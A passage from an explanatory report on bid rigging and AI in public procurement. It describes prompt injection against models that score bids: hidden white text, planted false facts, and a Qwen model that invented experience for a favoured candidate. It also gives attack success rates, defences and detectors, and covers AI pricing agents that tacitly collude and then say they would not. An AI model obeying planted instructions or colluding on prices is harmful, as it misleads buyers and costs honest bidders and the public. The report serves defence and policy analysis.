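Buyers can also make it harder for a cartel to police its members. When Japan's transport ministry began to score bids on quality as well as price, winning bids fell, whereas Chassang and Kawai argue that competition between the firms would have made them rise. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall to the subjective marks. A cartel can't reliably choose the winner if it doesn't know what marks officials will give. Scoring did not end collusion, since firms in the ministry's auctions later failed the near-tie tests.

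Hiding losing bids from the other bidders has a similar effect. It need not interfere with screening if the authority still receives every bid.

### Checks at unpredictable times

The best evidence on the timing of checks comes from outside procurement. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment in which inspectors visited market vendors on a predictable schedule in some areas and an unpredictable one in others. Undercover shoppers then measured illegal sales. Unpredictable visits cut these sales by about 24 percentage points, while predictable visits cut them by 9 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Frequent visits on a predictable schedule were especially unhelpful because vendors learned when to hide the goods, and hiding was about 3.5 times as common under that schedule as under any other.

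The effect was smaller in American nursing homes. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* finds that homes relaxed after an inspection and tried harder as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same cycle. Making the timing unpredictable would increase the homes' effort as much as 10% more inspections would.

Bid rigging differs from both cases because the evidence is in bids the buyer has already recorded. A cartel can't hide them the way a vendor can hide illegal goods for an afternoon. Surprise therefore matters less for the screen than for office searches, where firms could destroy notebooks and messages if they were warned.

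Announced checks can deter more than surprise checks. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) explain why police might concentrate their checks in short, intense periods. Suppose drivers slow down only if they think the chance of a fine is at least 2%, and the police can check only enough drivers to make the average chance 1%. If the police spread the checks evenly, nobody slows down. If they do all the checks on half the days and drivers know which days, the chance on those days is 2% and speeding falls. An authority with few investigators could similarly choose a market at random and announce that it will examine every tender there.

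### Whether to publish the test

Ticket inspectors face a similar choice between catching offenders and deterring them. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) explains that inspectors in plain clothes catch more fare dodgers but deter fewer than uniformed inspectors, who are easy to avoid.

Whether an authority should publish a screen depends partly on whether the screen is safe. A cartel can use the price-break test against its members only if they know about it, so an authority that relies on such a test should keep it secret. A safe test carries much less of this risk. Honest firms can pass it without knowing about it, so the main reason to publish it is to deter cartels, which won't lower their prices because of a test they don't know about.

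There is little evidence so far that publishing a test deters collusion. The firms that received letters from Kawai and Nakabayashi apparently passed the test without lowering their prices. A warning from an authority that can punish them might have more effect, but it would also give firms more reason to adapt to the test. For now, authorities seem right to hide their exact tests and thresholds while publicising fines, leniency and rewards, which work better when more people know about them.

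Authorities can also use tests that did not exist when the firms bid. The Japanese firms that bid in 2001 could not have prepared for the missing-bids test, which appeared two decades later. An authority can apply a new test to old bidding only if someone has kept the losing bids.

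## Language models that read and score bids

The formulas and screens described so far use prices, dates and the names of firms. Most large tenders also ask for a written proposal, which until recently only people could judge. Some buyers now use language models for part of the reading, so a bidder's wording can affect an automated evaluator directly.

### What buyers use

In April 2026 the water department of Zhejiang, an eastern Chinese province, began using a language model on individual tenders for water projects, and in September it extended the system to the whole province. It plans to cover every such tender by the end of the year, according to *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026).

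The system combines Qwen, a general-purpose Chinese language model, with more than 2,000 review rules. More than 30 water engineers spent about six months marking up examples to show where a proposal deals with each point and what a good answer looks like. They worked in pairs without seeing each other's marks, and a third engineer settled disagreements. Each engineer saw only a random selection of the points, which makes it harder for any of them to sell the full list to a bidder.

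The system checks whether each bid meets the formal requirements and compares the bidder's claims about past projects with provincial records. It then comments on the technical proposal, but human experts give the marks. For a river project in Shangyu district, it checked 288 bids against 122 formal requirements in 29 minutes. The reported accuracy is 99.9%. If that rate applies to each check, about 35 of the 35,136 checks were wrong, and a single error could disqualify a bidder. Officials still need to look at every bid the system would reject.

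Human review of the technical marks may be a weaker check on the system than it appears. In one pilot project, the experts' marks differed from the system's assessment by 5.1% on average, a gap more than 75% smaller than before they had its help. The department regards this as a sign of consistency. But the experts now see the system's opinion, and the department reviews large deviations and can enter them in its supervision records. Experts are probably more likely to have to explain their marks when they disagree with the system. The smaller gap could mean that they make fewer careless or corrupt judgments, or that they copy the system. The department could find out which by having some experts mark bids before they see the system's comments.

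National policy is more ambitious. In February 2026, guidelines from China's main planning agency and seven other agencies called for selected provinces and cities to start using AI that year to inspect tender documents, assist evaluators and identify bid rigging (Zhu, 2026, *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness*). The agencies want wider use across the country by the end of 2027. A spokesperson for the planning agency described a shift to "AI-led review with human assistance", the reverse of how Zhejiang describes its system. The guidelines also call for tools with "human-like" reasoning that can generate recommendations (The Standard, *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*). These are targets, and Chinese law still makes a committee of people responsible for evaluating bids.

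Much less is publicly known about the United States. No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Some evaluators may be pasting proposals into chatbots without permission, a practice that lawyers call shadow AI. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) explains how a losing bidder could challenge the result before the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims.

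Agencies have to judge proposals by the criteria they announced. Suppose a tender asks about experience with cloud computing, and a chatbot's summary criticises one bidder for having no sustainability plan. If the evaluator copies this criticism into the official findings, the agency has applied a criterion it never announced. The agency must also produce records that support its decision, which may be impossible if the evaluator kept neither the prompt nor the chatbot's answer.

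These are established grounds for a protest, but National Law Review does not name a case in which a bidder has used them against AI. Proving that an evaluator used a chatbot would be hard. One suggested warning sign is repeated phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail", which human evaluators also write.

Public bodies have gone further with AI in grants and aid than in procurement. Red.es, a Spanish state agency, uses it to summarise technical reports from a consulting-grant programme and check their coherence before an official validates them (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*). Albania's Diella was promoted as a way to clean up tenders but does not appear to have evaluated any.

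### A proposal that contains instructions

A price formula treats whatever a bidder enters as a number, so the bidder can affect the result only through that number's value. A language model receives the buyer's instructions and the bidder's proposal as text, often in one continuous sequence, and is trained to follow instructions written in ordinary language. It may therefore treat a sentence in the proposal as a command rather than as evidence. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a document so that an AI model will treat it as an instruction.

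The bidder needs no access to the buyer's computers. It submits a PDF, and the buyer's software extracts the text and passes it to the model. The extracted text can include words a person reading the page would not see, because they are white on a white background, one point high or outside the edge of the page. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers with a subtler method, a font that makes the instruction look like legitimate content.

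A bidder can also plant false information without instructing the model to do anything, such as a hidden list of projects it falsely claims to have completed. Bidders could always lie, but a human evaluator would have seen the lie and might have checked it. With hidden text, the official sees an accurate proposal while the model scores one that includes the false claims.

When a model compares several documents at once, text in one of them can also affect how it describes the others. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, gave two versions of a Qwen model three invented CVs for a data science job. Both versions chose a candidate with a doctorate in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid an instruction in the CV of a supermarket cashier, telling the model to choose him and portray the other candidates negatively, and both versions did so.

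The standard version invented technical experience for the cashier, which a recruiter could have caught by checking his CV. The other version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, argued that the cashier was a native German speaker who would fit in better. This is harder to refute because it rests on a fact. But when Wirth gave more convoluted instructions, the reasoning version included the phrase "reframed as" in its recommendation, which revealed the trick. The experiment shows how a model can turn a hidden command into a plausible argument, but it is too small to show how often this happens. Zhejiang's system also uses a Qwen model, though not necessarily one of these, and the department has published no attack tests that would show whether its 2,000 rules help.

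### How often the attacks succeed

Most of the best models resisted simple attacks in a large grading experiment. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on five criteria, for a total of up to 10 marks. They then added an instruction to give full marks, either one sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. They repeated every combination ten times, for roughly 40,000 gradings.

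Across the three leading model families, the instructions raised scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average. Wanjura and colleagues call this increase, about a quarter of a mark out of 10, negligible for most grading. It could matter more in a tender, where a small difference can decide who gets the whole contract. If quality is worth 50 points, the increase adds 1.3 points, which is more than the 0.3 points by which bidder A beat bidder B in the earlier example of a relative price score. The average also combines models whose scores barely changed with one whose scores changed quite a lot.

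*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested a task much closer to procurement, in which models had to extract prices and compliance details from suppliers' quotes. It also tested five other industrial tasks, such as classifying goods for customs. The attacks tried to make the model ignore its instructions, leave out information, change facts, alter the output format or reveal confidential text. They succeeded 65% of the time overall and 63% on the quotes.

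These rates probably overstate how often such attacks would succeed in a real tender. In half of the experimental conditions, Watson and colleagues added the malicious text to the end of the buyer's own prompt, which an outside bidder normally couldn't do. When they hid it in the document, the success rate across all tasks was 57%. They measured success by searching the output for telltale content, so an attack could count as successful even if the model recognised it and repeated the planted text in a warning. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for AI screening of job applicants, more usefully counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome.

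The choice of model made a large difference in both experiments. The table below also includes a third experiment, on scientific papers. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid an instruction to reject the paper in 484 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. They tested only Llama 3, an open model that they ran on a laptop.

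| Model | Task | Effect of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Grading papers | Close to zero |
| GPT-5.2 | Grading papers | Small |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Grading papers | More than 10 percentage points on long papers, with text at the beginning or middle |
| GPT-4o mini | Grading papers | Nearly 20 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet | Industrial documents | 11% of attacks succeeded |
| GPT-4o | Industrial documents | 56% succeeded |
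| Three small open models | Industrial documents | 84% to 90% succeeded |
| Llama 3 | Reviewing papers | Scores fell by 6.2 marks out of 10 with an English instruction |

Small and older models did much worse than the leading ones. This is a problem for buyers because small models are cheap and can run on a government's own computers, which keeps confidential bids away from outside companies. The strongest models in the table are about a year old, and their successors may resist these attacks better. However, nobody in these experiments tried to tailor the wording to a specific model, and a bidder competing for a large contract could afford to do so.

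The effect also depended on the language of the instruction. Llama 3 lowered its scores by 5.2 marks when the instruction was in Japanese and 4.2 when it was in Chinese, but by less than 0.1 when it was in Arabic, probably because the model had learned to follow instructions less well in Arabic. This does little to protect a buyer that works in Arabic, because a bidder could write the hidden text in English. The experiment also measures the model's weakness better than it represents a likely attack on a tender, since a bidder wants to raise its own score and normally cannot edit a rival's proposal.

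The models tested by Watson and colleagues were worse at resisting false facts than at resisting commands. Claude Sonnet never obeyed an instruction to override its task, but 45% of the attempts to change a fact succeeded. GPT-4o obeyed 30% of the override instructions and accepted every changed fact. A correction to a figure looks like a request a user might legitimately make, whereas an order to abandon the task is plainly out of place. Claude Sonnet did catch some of the cruder attempts to change facts. In one supplier's quote, it reported an embedded attempt to change the price to one cent and kept the real total of $11,040.

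Cisneros-González and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against an assistant they built for three municipal aid schemes. The assistant summarises applications, checks their eligibility and sends each one to the right office. Across four inexpensive 2026 models, 15.8% of attacks succeeded when the assistant had no defences. Attempts to send a file to the wrong office worked 38% of the time, but none of the 100 attempts to make an ineligible applicant look eligible did. Aid schemes have fixed criteria, such as an income limit, so the model has much less discretion than when it judges whether a construction plan in a tender is convincing.

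Instructions planted in a bid can work even when they are visible. With all the defence settings combined, 12.5% of attacks in visible free text succeeded, compared with 4.7% of those in hidden text and metadata. A bidder could put a visible instruction on page 300 of an appendix, where officials might not read it.

### Hidden text outside the laboratory

Job applications provide the best evidence of how often people try this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from a recruitment company and found hidden text in 2,030, or about 1%. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text contained only keywords, qualifications or experience, most often lists of skills. Based on the shares they report, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the model.

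Many of the keywords were probably not meant for language models. From 2019 to 2023, when employers mostly used simpler software that searched for matching words, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in the longer-running dataset already had hidden text. The rate rose to 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it fell because applicants had become more afraid of getting caught. They did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

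The true rate could be considerably higher. Zhang and colleagues found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both of their detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in as many as 3% of the résumés that passed, which would be more than the detectors found.

Lawyers have tried the same trick in court. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers who had hidden white text in a petition. The text told AI systems to review the petition but not to challenge it, and the court treated it as an attempt to manipulate its AI tools. The case was an ordinary dispute between a rural worker and a farm owner in the state of Pará, according to *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom*.

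Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes a Connecticut case in which a person without a lawyer put instructions in tiny white type in a filing against a weight-loss surgery company. The court imposed a sanction even though it does not use AI to review filings, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026). People evidently try such tricks without knowing whether a model will read the document.

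There appears to be no documented case of a bidder hiding instructions in a public tender. This is weak evidence that none has tried, because few buyers are known to use language models on bids and the losing proposals are usually confidential. A model that resists an attack is also unlikely to flag it in its output. In the grading experiment, the leading models' output mentioned the planted instruction in only 1.4% of trials. For Claude Opus 4.5, among the most resistant, the figure was 0.1%.

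Hidden text leaves stronger evidence than a phone call between rivals because it stays in the submitted file, where an investigator can find it years later with a better detector. A bidder that wants to avoid this risk can influence the model with ordinary visible prose.

### Writing for the model

Some advice on writing for AI is harmless. National Law Review tells contractors to assume that evaluators may use AI summaries, and to organise their writing clearly and use precise terms, which would also help human readers. Rewording a bid becomes a problem when it raises the score without improving the work offered.

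A bidder that knows which model the buyer uses can test drafts on it before bidding. Suppose the model's scores for differently worded versions of the same plan have a standard deviation of two points. A bidder that has AI write 20 versions, scores them all and submits the best can expect about 3.7 points more than with a single version, and the winning version doesn't have to contain any false statements. The bidder needs a good copy of the buyer's scoring instructions, which gives the buyer a reason to keep the details secret. But buyers have to publish their criteria, and those may be enough to write a useful approximation of the instructions.

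Ji warns that bidders may study the system's preferences and generate proposals to match. Zeng Zhen, chief engineer of a Zhejiang water-engineering institute, says the system may also undervalue original designs because they lie outside the historical data. A bidder that wants a high mark would then do best to propose something conventional.

Models may also give higher scores to prose that resembles their own. Cisneros-González and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. To reduce this last bias, they used a judge from a different model family than the four models they tested. A buyer can't fully copy this precaution, because it doesn't control which models its bidders use. A firm that wrote its own proposal could therefore lose points to one that used a model similar to the buyer's. The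 size of this effect in real tenders seems to be unknown.

AI writing can narrow the differences between bidders' quality scores even if the evaluator has no such bias. A proposal consultant's commentary for Federal News Network, *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), argues that a well-written proposal is becoming a minimum expectation instead of an advantage. Suppose firm A bids £100,000 and gets 34 of 50 quality points, while firm B bids £110,000 and gets 42. If the other 50 points are for price, scored relative to the lowest bid, B wins by 87.5 to 84. If AI then improves the writing in both proposals and raises their quality marks to 40 and 43, A wins by 90 to 88.5, although neither firm's ability to do the work has changed. The new result is worse for the buyer if the old marks reflected real differences in skill, and better if they mostly rewarded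 good writing.

Courts are unlikely to solve this by banning AI-written bids. An Italian regional court ruled in 2025 that tools such as ChatGPT can legitimately form part of a bid for a public contract, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Public Contracts*.

Cartels can use the same tools to disguise shared work. In a May 2026 tender for legal-services software, an authority in the Chinese city of Shenzhen prohibited abnormally similar bids and bids prepared on the same device. It can detect a shared device from identification codes in the files. Firms that collude can face a ban of one to three years and a fine of 1% to 2% of the contract's value. These rules are suited to catching cartels that copy and paste, but a language model can rewrite one technical proposal in five different styles within minutes. The Spanish firms that shared technical material would have had to do this by hand.

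Similar wording in bids is becoming weaker evidence of collusion, because honest rivals may use the same language model to answer the same questions. Matching mistakes or unusual technical choices would be stronger evidence. For example, if two firms propose the same wrong pipe diameter, a shared writing tool is an unlikely explanation unless the tool made the error.

### What the defences can do

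Cisneros-González and colleagues tested several defences on their municipal assistant. One inserts markers throughout the applicant's text to signal that the text is untrusted. Another separates the text more clearly from the instructions. A third, called a guardrail, screens the text for anything that looks like a command before the model reads it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest files processed without error |
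|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 80.5% |
| Markers | 11.5% | 59.0% |
| Clearer separation | 10.8% | 78.0% |
| Guardrail | 5.3% | 80.5% |
| All three | 2.3% | 59.0% |

The combination stops the most attacks, but when attacks are rare, its extra mistakes on honest files outweigh the few extra attacks it stops. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files contain an attack, about the same rate as hidden text in résumés. The guardrail alone would let through about 0.5 attacks, and the combination about 0.2. But the combination would make at least one mistake in 406 of the 990 honest files, compared with 193 for the guardrail. In a tender, such mistakes could make honest bidders lose the contract.

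The guardrail cut the success rate of attempts to misroute a file from 38% to 2%, but attempts to falsify the summary succeeded 8% of the time with or without it. A planted income figure looks like any other figure in an application, so the guardrail has no command to catch. The 8% rests on only 100 attempts in each setting, and the AI judge tended to count too many summaries as falsified, but the result fits what Watson and colleagues found with false facts. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who could see the guardrail's rules would presumably reword the commands, as the Japanese firms apparently changed their bids after learning about the near-tie test.

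Checking important facts against an independent source is a better defence against false data, and Zhejiang already does this for past projects. It works only where a reliable record exists, so a database can confirm that a firm built a dam in 2022 but not that its plan for the next one is sound.

Buyers can look for hidden text by comparing what a person would see on the page with what the software extracts. Zhang and colleagues built one detector that looks for tiny or camouflaged letters and another that compares an image of the page with its text. The second should also catch words disguised by an altered font, even if their size and colour are normal. Neither detector would stop a visible instruction or a proposal that a bidder has tuned to the model.

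Buyers can also limit what a bidder gains by deceiving the model. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the grant funder La Caixa uses language models to find the weakest proposals. Two human experts then review the lowest-scoring ones, and the funder rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts agree with the model that it is weak. An applicant that tricks the model into giving a high score gets past this stage but still faces three detailed expert reviews. A similar arrangement would save a public buyer less time than letting the model set the final marks, and it would work only if the later reviewers did not see the model's score.

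## Bidders that are AI agents

Bidders can also use AI to set their prices. In Russia's 2018 robot cases, people had decided in advance how low the software could bid. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, may arrive at a high price without being told to collude. If its rivals' agents do the same, the buyer pays more than it would under competition, even though the firms made no agreement.

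### Why an agent stops undercutting

Most of the early evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. For a bidder, the situation could be the bids in the last auction, and the action its next bid. After each auction it revises one entry:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best value available next)

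Here *α* sets how quickly the program learns, and *δ* is again the weight on the next round. The program bids mostly at random at first, then increasingly chooses the bid with the highest value. Because the formula includes the next round, a bid that wins this round can have a low value if it makes rivals bid low in the next.

In 2020 Calvano and three co-authors showed that two pricing programs could learn to collude in a simulated market for similar products. The programs responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which shrank over several rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that the programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude.

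Tai (2026), in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, had two Q-learning firms with no costs bid 100,000 times for the same kind of contract in a lowest-price auction. Firms could bid up to 1 in steps of 1/6, so competition would have brought the price down to 1/6. In the run that Tai describes in detail, both firms settled at about 2/3 and split the contract, earning 1/3 each.

Undercutting with a bid of 1/2 would have earned a firm 1/2 instead of 1/3, a gain of 1/6. But one of the programs had learned to respond to that bid by bidding 1/6 in the next auction. The undercutting firm could then earn at most 1/12, by matching that bid, which is 1/4 less than it would have earned by colluding. Tai's programs weighted profit in the next auction at 95% of profit in the current one, which makes the loss equivalent to about 0.24 today. That is more than the gain of 1/6, so a single round of retaliation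 is enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each copy saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI. Prices settled well above the competitive level, and were higher still when the instructions repeated the aim of maximising profit instead of pointing out that a lower price usually sells more.

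The models' notes suggest why. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. It set a substantially higher price. Avoiding retaliation is therefore part of the reason, though probably not all of it, because only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars.

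The effect has persisted through at least one change of model generation. In February 2026 the same team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, which is 22% above the competitive price of 1.47, while the monopoly price was 1.92. The firms captured only about 43% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

### Results from auctions

The outcome of an auction depends heavily on what the agents are told. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied Q-learning bidders in a sale where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The bidders settled on low bids when they learned only whether they had won. When they also learned the lowest bid that would have won, they could work out what every other bid would have earned, and they became highly competitive.

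Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 bidders the same extra information in a similar auction, but this alone did not make the bidding competitive. Bidders told that lower bids mean lower payments still bid well below the item's value, while bidding was almost fully competitive among those told instead that higher bids win more often.

| Experiment | Bidders | What they were told | Price under competition | Price reached |
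|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Skrzypacz, sale | 2, Q-learning | Whether they won | Close to 100% of value | Average bid 24% of value |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz, sale | 2, Q-learning | Also the lowest winning bid | Close to 100% of value | Close to competitive |
| Fish and colleagues, sale | 2, GPT-4 | Lowest winning bid; low bids cost less | 100% of value | About 77% of value |
| Fish and colleagues, sale | 2, GPT-4 | Lowest winning bid; high bids win more | 100% of value | About 99% of value |
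| Tai, procurement | 2, Q-learning | Both bids in the last auction | 17% of the ceiling | 60% of the ceiling |
| Tai, procurement | 3, Q-learning | Bids in the last auction | 17% of the ceiling | 33% of the ceiling |

The GPT-4 auction results come from only 12 runs for each set of instructions. Tai's competitive price also depends on the size of the bidding steps. With smaller steps, that price would be close to zero, so it would be misleading to say that collusion multiplied the price by 3.6.

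Publishing the winning bid may make simple learning programs compete harder, but it also helps human cartels check whether their members have cheated. A buyer would have to know what kind of bidder it faced before deciding whether to publish it.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

Tai's programs would need 274 years to finish learning if they took part in one auction a day, and they would lose money while they experimented. Firms could avoid both problems by training them in simulation, but a program trained against one partner may do badly against a different one.

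Collusion also weakens when the agents differ or when there are many of them. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents, which gave weight to future profits, raised prices by 22%. The increase fell to 10% when one agent considered only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data than the other. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, but four raised them by 11% and five by 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting coordination. On these figures, a tender with five bidders, as in Coventry, would be fairly safe from this kind of collusion, but one with two or three would not.

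The lowest-price rule may itself offer some protection against collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game*, Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024) modelled a public tender in which each firm chooses between a fair price and a collusive one. A firm profits from the collusive price only if every other firm chooses it too. If one of five equal firms chooses the fair price while the rest collude, it wins the whole contract instead of a fifth. Several kinds of learning agent usually failed to coordinate on the collusive price. These results may differ from Tai's partly because Tai's agents had seven possible bids instead of two and so could retaliate in more ways.

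Another objection is that businesses use software other than Q-learning. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the main bidding systems on advertising platforms spread a fixed budget over many auctions, which is a different problem from the one Q-learning solves. This difference is a good reason not to apply the Q-learning results to online advertising, but it matters less for a builder bidding on a few large contracts.

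By contrast, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found tacit collusion among agents using a small open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The agents started within five cents of the competitive price, so high starting prices do not explain the result. If anything, adding random noise to the market made the collusion worse.

### Would a firm choose a colluding agent?

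In many of these experiments, both firms use the same agent, but a firm might prefer an agent that exploits a cooperative rival. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different instructions, the agent with the more competitive instructions earned more.

Luo and colleagues therefore treated the choice of agent itself as a game. They first trained many agents and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they resisted a rival trying to exploit them. Each of two firms then chose a type of agent and how fast it should adapt, but the agent was not matched with the partner it had trained with. Luo and colleagues looked for pairs of choices that neither firm would want to change.

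They measured collusion as the share of the possible gain from a monopoly that the firms captured:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When costs were equal, Q-learning firms that chose sensibly still reached an index of about 70% in one stable outcome and 50% in another. These figures are for 10,000 rounds of pricing, which would take about three months for an online seller that changes its price every 15 minutes. Agents that initially expected little cooperation colluded less.

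Collusion largely disappeared when the firms had unequal costs. The firm with the lower cost, 0.8 against 1, did better with a competitive agent because it could profitably undercut its rival. Calvano and co-authors had found an index of about 76% with a larger cost difference, but they had given both firms the same algorithm and settings. The newer result seems more relevant to construction tenders, where distance and workload give firms different costs. However, it assumes that each firm knows the other's costs.

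Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with four possible prices over 50 rounds, a realistic length for procurement, equal to about four years of monthly tenders. Without a history of play, the model mostly priced competitively, unlike the older GPT-4 agents. But two versions that had seen a history of play against robustly collusive opponents came close to full collusion, and neither firm would have gained by switching to any of the other five versions tested. One of these versions could also restore high prices after a long spell of competition.

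The GPT-5.2 result suggests that the difference from GPT-4 is not only because newer models collude less. It could come from the smaller model, the instructions, the shorter run or the coarser prices. The role of history is more worrying for public buyers, because a firm could give its agent the published bids from past tenders. If a human cartel had rigged that market, the agent would learn the cartel's prices from those bids.

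### Which screens would notice

Tests of whether bids are consistent with competition, such as those of Chassang and Kawai, do not depend on how the bidders came to collude. If two of Tai's agents tied at 2/3, their bids would be hard to reconcile with competition, because either agent could have won the whole contract by bidding slightly less. If they kept tying, they would also fail the safe test that counts narrow losses and ties.

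However, AI could make that test less useful by making bids cheaper to prepare. The less a bid costs, the more often an honest firm can afford to lose narrowly. If AI cut the bidding cost in the earlier example from £2,000 to £500, the limit on narrow losses would rise from 25% of tenders to 100%, and the test couldn't flag anyone. An authority could count only narrower losses, but it would then catch fewer colluding firms.

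Classifiers trained on human cartels may not work on AI bidders, even if their training labels were unbiased. Agents that have merely stopped undercutting each other have no designated winner to protect, so their bids may lack the bunching and wide gaps that these classifiers use to detect collusion.

Suppose three firms would bid 70, 73 and 78 under competition, but their agents settle on prices 40% higher, at 98, 102.2 and 109.2. Huber and Imhof's simple two-screen model gives both sets of bids the same 38% probability of collusion, because it uses only the relative distances between bids. Human cartels would struggle to maintain the uniform markup that Bajari and Ye described, but agents that retaliate against low bids might make it stable. The auctions run by Tai and by Fish and colleagues can't show whether agents would do so, because every bidder had the same cost or value.

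No one appears to have published a test of a classifier trained on cartel data on bids from AI agents. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it examines a different way for agents to harm a buyer. If two firms use the same language model, their bids may rise and fall together even if neither model responds to the other.

Suppose each of two firms is equally likely to bid anything between £100,000 and £130,000. If they bid independently, the lower bid averages £110,000. If they always bid the same amount, it averages £115,000. Each firm's bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that examines one firm at a time can't tell the cases apart, however much data it uses.

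Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 20 language models from 19 developers, each with three different sets of instructions, bidding in a sale won by the highest bid. After controlling for everything the models knew about the item, they found a correlation of 0.053 between two bidders using the same model and almost exactly zero between bidders using different models.

A correlation of 0.053 is real but tiny. If the unexplained part of each bid has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £5,000, this correlation would cost the buyer of a £100,000 contract about £76. The correlation also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It was 0.053 at a temperature of 0.3 but indistinguishable from zero at 1.0, the default for OpenAI's models when Fish and colleagues ran their experiments.

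Bajari and Ye's conditional independence test compares pairs of firms and can detect a strong shared pattern in their bids. Failing it is reliable evidence of collusion only if firms that don't communicate also bid independently. Two honest firms that use the same AI model could violate that assumption and fail the test.

The problem may be large in practice. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. A test that flagged only 5% of the pairs they treated as honest would have had to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. More data would not have lowered that threshold. Some of the most closely matched bidders belonged to one operator using several names. This is lawful in those auctions, but in a public tender such a match could reveal shill bidders.

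Xu and colleagues suggest counting the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. On one day in their data, 40 bidding names belonged to 23 operators. A public buyer could ask each firm which model sets its price, and treat five bids as weaker evidence of competition if the same model had produced all of them.

### Harm without an agreement

US antitrust law generally requires an agreement, or a "meeting of the minds", for collusion to be illegal. If two firms separately tell their agents to maximise profit and the agents collude, the firms have not made an agreement, and Tai concludes that the collusion would generally not break the law. The usual argument for this rule is that a firm can't set a price sensibly while ignoring how its rivals will respond. The argument is weaker for software, because a court could order a firm to use an agent that doesn't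 see its rivals' past bids.

Firms face more legal risk if they adopt an algorithm on the understanding that competitors will use it too and that it will help stabilise prices, because that understanding could itself be evidence of an agreement. In advice that Fish and colleagues quote, the law firm Winston & Strawn warns against this.

The US Justice Department expects companies to know how their pricing tools work. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues also quote, the department's Daniel Glad said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The quoted remarks are about what a serious compliance programme requires, not whether high prices from independent agents are illegal. A company also cannot rely on asking the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents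 had done something very similar in their experiments.

European competition law can apply to firms that have no agreement with each other. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted guidelines under which shared pricing algorithms can help to show collective dominance, according to *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) by the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. Collective dominance means that several firms together hold the kind of market power that regulators usually look for in a single firm. Holding such power is lawful, and the guidelines cover abuses that shut out competitors, so they would not obviously apply to agents that only keep prices high. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has also examined competition in the AI agents sector in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026).

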